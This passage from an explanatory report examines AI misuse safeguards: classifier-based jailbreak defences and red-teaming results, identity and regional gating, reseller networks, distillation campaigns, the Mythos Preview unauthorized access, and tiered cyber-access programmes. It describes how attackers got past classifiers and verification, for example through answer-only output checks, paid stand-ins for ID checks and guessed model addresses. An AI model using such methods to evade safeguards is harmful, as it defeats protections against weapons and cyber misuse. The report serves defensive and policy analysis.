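The output classifier has a harder job, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In training, the researchers calculate this estimate as:

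estimate = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The highest score matters in real use because the system can't take back a decision to stop. But training on the highest score from the start is unstable, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. The researchers therefore begin with ω at 0 and raise it to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Sharma and colleagues then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on false positives, which inconvenience legitimate users. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A provider worried about a catastrophic harm could instead fix the share of attacks it is willing to miss and accept the false positives that follow.

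### The first red-teaming trial

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Sharma and colleagues ran a red-teaming trial through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all questions in a field. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

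The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five.

One report at first seemed completely successful, but it had benefited from an error in how Anthropic connected the parts. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

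The prototype in this trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusal training stopped 14%.

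The trial's participants never attacked this second version. The paper therefore had good evidence that a gate could be robust and that a gate could be usable, but not yet that the same gate could be both.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with refusal training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training seems to have added little against people trying hard to bypass it.

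Partial success may be of little use to an attacker who needs many correct answers. The most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting each answer would have a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. This assumes that the questions are equally hard and independent, and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from another source.

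### Screening in stages

Later attackers did find universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer implementation of the two-classifier design with eight questions. Four jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find, got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Some attacks worked because the output classifier checked only the answer, which looked harmless without the question.

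Jailbreaking took attackers time and could also leave them with a much less capable model. Two of the techniques cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. A better jailbreak might weaken the model less.

The researchers' first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat than the older pair but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier only escalates, its false alarms rarely lead to a refusal, so it can use little compute and be oversensitive.

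Their final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W* · *activations* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are the learned values, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

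The probe's score is averaged over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If the probe escalates an exchange to the classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which would be roughly 5,500 escalations and 50 refusals per 100,000 requests.

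The results for all four designs were:

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

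A serious jailbreak here is one that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that answered all eight questions.

The large fall in computation is well supported, but the evidence that the final version is harder to break is thinner. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if jailbreaks occurred independently. The difference from the two-classifier cascade is negligible, since its rate would have produced 1.7. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

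The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on which baseline is used. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own test of the older design gave 0.073%. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third.

Anthropic has since used the staged design in a public model. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards first examine the model's activations, then use a classifier to make the final decision on anything suspicious. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside attackers spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

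### Choosing a safety margin

A low threshold can protect against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although they are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then reaches material in the margin, such as routine defensive work, rather than the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model.

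At launch, the classifier's safety margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. It announced in August 2026 that these changes had reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Users could ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

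Unlike moving the threshold, retraining can reduce false positives and false negatives together, because the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests but gave no detection rates, so it is unclear how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from a smaller margin.

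### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the request. Anthropic's main alternative is a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the response depends on the subject. Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests may go to Opus 4.8. The system blocks outright any request that tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, which someone could use for distillation (training another model on its outputs).

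Rerouting makes both kinds of error less harmful. A legitimate user gets a weaker answer instead of none, and an attacker gets only what the older model would give them. The provider can therefore use a more sensitive classifier. If a weaker answer harms a user a tenth as much as a refusal, for example, rerouting ten legitimate requests does the same harm as refusing one. The older model must itself be safe enough, so it keeps its own safeguards and may refuse too.

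Users see a notice when the model changes, and each answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If a user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can cause a switch.

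Anthropic also uses billing to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. For biology, distillation and frontier model development, it charges for requests even when it blocks them before the model has answered. This makes evasion slightly more expensive for someone who makes thousands of attempts. Anthropic also charges people whom the classifier has blocked by mistake, although it says these categories have the fewest false positives.

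*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or fell back to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Such records help a provider investigate misuse that the system didn't block.

### How long experts need

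Outside tests are valuable because developers choose the conditions of their own trials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though the institute had still found weaknesses in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times behind that comparison. The first model took about 10 minutes to jailbreak, using an attack that was already public, and the second took over seven hours.

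Protection varies by subject too. According to Davies, who works at the institute, jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that developers strengthen safeguards by working on them directly rather than by building better models.

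*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

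Skilled attackers may do much better. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The institute's testers had extensive inside information about the safeguards, while FAR.AI's toolkit mostly recombined known techniques. The $14,000 estimate is best read as the cost to an attacker with little expertise of their own.

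The cheapest route matters most, as with open-weight models, because an attacker whom Fable 5 blocks can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead, if Grok is capable enough for the job.

### Purposes that nobody can check

Better classifiers don't solve the problem in Anthropic's high-risk category, because a hired tester and a criminal need the same help and can both claim permission. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers in biology also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

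Safe completions avoid part of the problem by giving everyone the information that would be safe in anyone's hands. OpenAI's policy still considers a user's stated purpose when it is bad. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a user who says they want to blow up a building is refused even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This makes sense because people have a reason to invent a good purpose but very little reason to invent a bad one. However, it only stops attackers who reveal what they intend to do.

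Supporters of a uniform gate can reply that checking purposes properly would require identity data, which has its own drawbacks. A gate that screens only the request works for anonymous users and for people with no employer to vouch for them. There are no privileged accounts for attackers to steal, and nobody has to decide which professions deserve access. Such a gate can also be quicker to apply. The export controls on Fable 5 led to a worldwide suspension because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, but it could apply the new classifier without knowing users' identities.

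The reply is good where legitimate users rarely need what the gate withholds. It is weaker in biology and cybersecurity, where the same rule affects people very differently. A virologist may trigger the virology classifier every day, while a novelist may never do so. Providers have also begun to treat users differently. Anthropic considers "account trust signals", and OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

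## Screening who asks: accounts, identity checks and regional bans

A provider that cannot tell a hired tester from a criminal by their requests can look for evidence about the person. Almost every online service does a little of this when someone opens an account. Banks do much more through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity and business before serving them, and AI companies have borrowed the term.

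The available checks form a rough ladder:

| Check | What it proves | Cost to an honest user | Cost to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | someone can read that inbox | seconds | almost nothing |
| Phone number | someone can receive a text at that number | a minute, and a phone | about 8 cents to $5 |
| Payment card | the card works and the billing details match | a card from an accepted country | no reliable price |
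| Government ID and live selfie | a person who looks like the photo had the document | minutes, a valid document, some privacy | no reliable price; perhaps tens of dollars |
| Business registration | a company with that name and number exists | paperwork, plus a representative's ID | no reliable price |
| Professional credential | an institution vouches for someone's training or job | little for those who have one, possibly years for others | no reliable price |
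| Hardware security key | whoever logs in has a particular device | tens of dollars, and trouble if they lose it | no reliable price; nothing if the owner cooperates |

### What a phone number costs

Only the phone check has good price data. Many services text a code to each new user to confirm that the account belongs to someone with a real phone, and presumably to a real person. Vendors get around this with "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes and pass them to paying customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko et al., 2025), a study in *Science*, tracked these vendors' prices over the year to July 2025.

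Their data come from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, a price index they built. According to its *Methodology*, they found 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and chose those that published prices and stock and sold verifications of similar quality. A script records the price and the number available for each combination of country and platform. The index weights prices by stock, so 900 verifications at 10 cents and 100 at $1 would average 19 cents. It covers over 500 platforms, including OpenAI.

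The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a verification at $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. The global average was 8 cents for Meta and 10 cents for X, compared with 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly.

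Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID, which makes it hard to buy thousands of SIMs anonymously. Vendors need physical SIMs for reliable verifications because many platforms have learned to block virtual numbers, which businesses buy in bulk over the internet. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as virtual, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

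Such rules have two limits. One SIM can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a vendor who pays $20 for a card and uses it 200 times needs only 10 cents per account to recover the cost. And a rule in Japan protects only platforms that require a Japanese number. If an AI provider accepts numbers from most of the world, buyers can still verify accounts there for roughly the British or Russian price.

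The list price also excludes failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per working account at the first rate and 29 cents at the second. Even $1.24 would deter only someone who needed many accounts.

### Cards, documents and credentials

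Anthropic also requires a payment card from a supported country and a matching billing address at sign-up. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a trade in cards and accounts that gets around these checks. Some of the accounts run on stolen or fraudulent cards, so someone else is billed and the reseller pays almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of the accounts do this.

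In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards as acceptable, but not scans, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, for example to review an appeal. An honest user with the right document may need only a few minutes, but must trust a second company with images of their face and ID, and some people have no acceptable document. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face the check.

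Qian describes two ways to get past Claude's identity check. One is to generate a fake document and a moving fake face with AI. The other is to pay a real person to complete the check. Recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America to find these people. This method is harder to detect because the face and document are genuine and match. Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research, and gives neither a price nor a success rate for getting past Claude's check.

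The nearest figure comes from Worldcoin, which registers people by scanning their irises. Qian reports that black-market sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30, but this is only a rough guide because Worldcoin's check was different. A buyer may not need to pass the check at all, since DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security firm's survey of account sellers, found people selling accounts that had already passed one.

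Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number, as well as their representative's ID. These details show that a company exists, but not who owns it. Ownership matters because since September 2025 Anthropic has barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported regions. To enforce that rule properly, Anthropic would have to trace owners through several layers of companies, some of them in countries that keep ownership private.

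There is even less evidence about professional credentials, though impostors clearly want them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names education accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has tightened verification for all three, but it doesn't say how applicants fooled the earlier checks or how much money or effort that took.

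A hardware security key produces a cryptographic signature when its owner logs in, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. This makes it useful for protecting accounts with special access. But the key contains no information about who the owner is, and it doesn't prevent an owner from logging in and letting somebody else use the account.

### Barring a country

Most of these checks also give evidence of where someone is. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it enforces this by checking phone numbers, payment cards, billing addresses and IP addresses.

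Chinese developers get round the ban through resellers known as "transfer stations". The developer changes a setting so that their software sends requests to the reseller's server outside China. The server forwards each request from one of the reseller's accounts, passes back the answer, and charges the developer in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees the server's location and the identity of whoever opened the account. Nobody checks the developer, so stricter checks affect only the reseller, who runs this as a business.

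Qian found that few businesses run the whole operation. Some register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or cards, and others run the servers and find customers. If Anthropic bans a server's accounts, the suppliers are still in business and can equip a replacement within hours.

Evading the ban is usually cheaper than paying the official price. Resellers charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, and their discounts range from 70% to 90%. They can charge so little partly because they collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives to new accounts. If the only expense were a phone verification at the average US price, each credit would be worth 19 times its cost. Resellers also exploit education discounts and split a $200 monthly subscription among several customers.

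Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 such services and found that many secretly substituted weaker models. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through Google's official service. The reseller can also read and keep every prompt and answer. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records, but nobody has verified how common that is. A criminal who used a transfer station would therefore risk getting poor answers and exposing their plans to a stranger, which makes evasion somewhat harder than just paying the advertised price.

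The ban does stop people who follow the rules, such as a scrupulous researcher in Beijing. Less scrupulous researchers there can get Claude from resellers at a discount. Qian's list of the resellers' customers includes professors, students and hobbyists, most of whom have no harmful purpose.

#### Nationality instead of location

The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required harder screening than a regional ban. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. An American phone number or bank card is not evidence of citizenship, and a driving licence generally isn't either. Of the documents Anthropic accepts, only passports and some national identity cards would establish citizenship, and Anthropic had asked only some users for any document.

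The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so it is unclear how much proof would have satisfied it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. A company that fully adopted such controls would have to ask all its users for a passport or its equivalent, including the great majority who want help with an email or a spreadsheet.

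### The distillation campaigns

In the largest known test of the China ban, three Chinese AI developers allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accused the companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February 2026 and said their purpose was to train their own models by distillation.

Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and 150,000 to DeepSeek's. The campaigns concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as writing code and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

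The developers bought access through commercial resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through request metadata, which in some cases pointed to particular employees.

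The 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 per account. An individual programmer could easily send that many, so a limit that stopped these accounts would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

At the average US price in the phone index, verifying 24,000 accounts at sign-up would have cost about $6,200. At the Japanese price, it would have cost $118,000, still less than a cent per exchange. If every account had instead needed a recruited person at $30, the bill would have been $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. That is a more serious obstacle, but probably not a decisive one for a company that trains large models. The companies could also have cut the bill to $72,000 by running 6,700 exchanges through each account, which would have required only 2,400 people.

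An ID check therefore hinders bulk users most when the provider also limits how much each account can do. It is much weaker against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because that person pays the $30 only once.

Qian objects that American accounts of these campaigns wrongly assume the Chinese labs designed the reseller network for distillation, when most of the resellers' customers are ordinary developers looking for cheap access. Qian seems right about the market, although Anthropic does report that the labs bought from commercial services with other customers. Qian's account is more discouraging for anyone designing a gate, because a network that serves a whole country's programmers would still have customers if the three labs stopped buying, whereas one built by those labs might disappear.

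#### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

Over the following months, the US government began making the accusations too. In April a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic had named. It says that the six extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

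The agencies describe more routes than Anthropic had. Besides transfer stations, the companies used cloud providers and legitimate services that bundle many models, and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which Anthropic released after introducing ID checks. If so, neither those checks nor the tighter verification Anthropic announced in February closed the routes.

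They ask US companies to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum use, and to share their findings with each other. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A provider that did this to the wrong account would give a legitimate customer worse answers without telling them.

China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and accused Washington of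 a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

The ministry has a point about distillation, which both Anthropic and the agencies accept is legitimate in itself. *Global Times* also complains that the advisory contains no evidence, and the agencies do state most of their conclusions without support. At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025. Still, neither ministry addressed the false accounts in its reported remarks. Even if distillation is fair competition, these companies could have got past a ban, and Qian's independent account of the resellers makes it quite plausible that they did.

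### The Mythos Preview access

Resellers defeat the gates on publicly available services by supplying accounts in bulk. A gate that admits only a small, hand-picked group can fail when one insider lets an outsider in, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic had decided not to make this model generally available, because it could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. Instead, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations. The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

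The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that members of a private Discord channel got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement. The channel collects information on unreleased models. One of the members worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and the group used that person's access to a contractor's system. They guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others, which they knew partly from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026).

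The group used the model regularly for two weeks and then demonstrated it to Bloomberg, which published the story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's system. The group said it was only curious, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays its claim that it kept to harmless tasks. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, concluded that China must already have gained access too, but no public evidence supports this.

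None of the checks on the ladder would clearly have helped. The contractor was a real person with a job, and could presumably have shown a passport, a selfie and proof of employment. A security key would have stopped a stranger with a stolen password, but not a colleague sharing a login.

If the reports are accurate, anyone inside the contractor's system who knew Mythos's address could use the model. The address therefore served as a capability, or access token, that people could guess. Anthropic could have prevented this by checking every request to Mythos against a list of people approved for that model.

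Even with a perfect list, an approved user could let an outsider in. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and thought a leak was bound to happen. If 3,000 people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. With 300 people it would be 26%, but fewer defenders could then have used the model to fix their software.

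## Giving verified users fewer blocks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic now combine gating by actor with gating by action. Strict classifiers screen users by default, and users who pass vetting get looser ones for work the company has approved. An attacker who borrows or steals a vetted account can therefore do more than an ordinary user, but the looser classifiers still block some requests.

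### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives a clear example of such a gate. It compares answers at different levels of Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for vetted defenders. In the example, the user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in web software, along with documentation. A defender might need this to check that a fix works, but a criminal could use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

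By default, either the system blocks the request and tells the user how to apply for the programme, or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

The user then asks to run the attack against a live target. The model refuses even for the verified defender, but offers to help check systems the defender owns. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for the highest level of access, builds the tool. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable, so the access levels differ more in what they permit than in the models' capability.

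The follow-up request names a target but gives no evidence that the user is allowed to test it. OpenAI relies on vetting, limits on approved use, and monitoring to make up for this. It says broader access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, originally had one level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, explaining that its public models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers:

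| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | individuals and organisations | organisations only | organisations only |
| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
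| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer | none |

Every tier includes the same models. An organisation that moves up gets permission for riskier work, not a better model.

To apply for Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID, organisations give their registration details, and both describe their security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their profession. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

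A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, must document the employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized applicants must show that they are permitted to test critical infrastructure and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic and the US government review these applicants together.

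Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes an invented career harder to pass off, but the accepted credentials probably differ a lot in how hard they are to get. Credit for finding a single flaw may become easier to earn as AI models find more of them. Anthropic also lets refused applicants try again after seven days. This gives an honest firm time to find a missing document, but it also lets an impostor learn which evidence works, much as a terrorist group could test airline screening with harmless flights.

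#### Rules after approval

The security rules are meant to prevent unapproved people from using approved accounts. Defense members must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and that they replace API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a code that lets software use the model, so replacing it limits how long a stolen one works. From 15 December 2026, Defense members will have to use login methods that resist phishing and stop using long-lived keys.

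The two higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access also requires a single company login system and malware protection. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets the login requirements. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement that it complies. An organisation that exceeds its user cap in the developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the cap.

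Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme if it proceeds without that approval. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also considers approving defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write prompts. If it did, one vetted firm could pass on requests from any number of unknown people, as the Claude resellers in China do.

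Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on. A false identity therefore doesn't unlock the prohibited acts, as it could if passing either check were enough. Anthropic warns members that its classifiers will still block some permitted work by mistake.

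### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August 2026 the company introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier, while OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards by tier. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red organisations can get fewer refusals from Astra and are eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

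When Astra refuses a task, a Blue user must therefore take it to a less capable model. OpenAI says it is working to remove this restriction. Until then, neither honest Blue users nor attackers who take over their accounts can get Astra with fewer refusals.

Individual members must be at least 18, verify their identity, and have a paid plan and a physical security key (a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count). Software that uses OpenAI's API must also request Daybreak access in each call, or the standard safeguards apply. This keeps a company from relaxing safeguards for all its traffic because one team needed an exception. Anthropic similarly has administrators assign access to particular workspaces or roles, although on its Team plan every user gets it.

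OpenAI has been stricter than Anthropic about client work. In its June 2026 guidance, OpenAI barred members from reselling access or using it for customers, and it offered no separate route for managed services.

#### OpenAI's verification error

OpenAI later found a technical problem in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those users to apply again under the current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. The notice did not include the number of affected accounts or a description of the fault.

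OpenAI's remedy suggests that some people had gained access without a proper check. If so, the error may have let in people who should have failed, before the correction shut out qualified users. A classifier's mistake usually affects one request or conversation, but a mistake about a person affects all their security work until somebody corrects it. Someone who lost access while responding to an attack would have had to go back to a model that blocks much of that work.

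Users also have little recourse if they fail verification. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but honest applicants can't easily find out what went wrong.

### One model behind two gates

Fable and Mythos, which share one underlying model, take this approach further. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 except for its more permissive safeguards. The public gets the model's full ability in ordinary programming, and Anthropic can give a newly approved hospital or bank access to Mythos without training a new model.

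The disadvantage is that Fable has all of Mythos's capabilities. Only classifiers and refusals separate the two, so someone who jailbreaks Fable gets at least some of those capabilities without applying for access. Jailbreaking a model that had never learned these skills would be much less useful.

This was apparently the US government's concern when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique the company had seen was narrow and turned up a few minor, already known flaws, all of which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, although its vetted users had much less need for a jailbreak. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which was using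 Mythos, was among the organisations affected.

#### Giving users the result without the model

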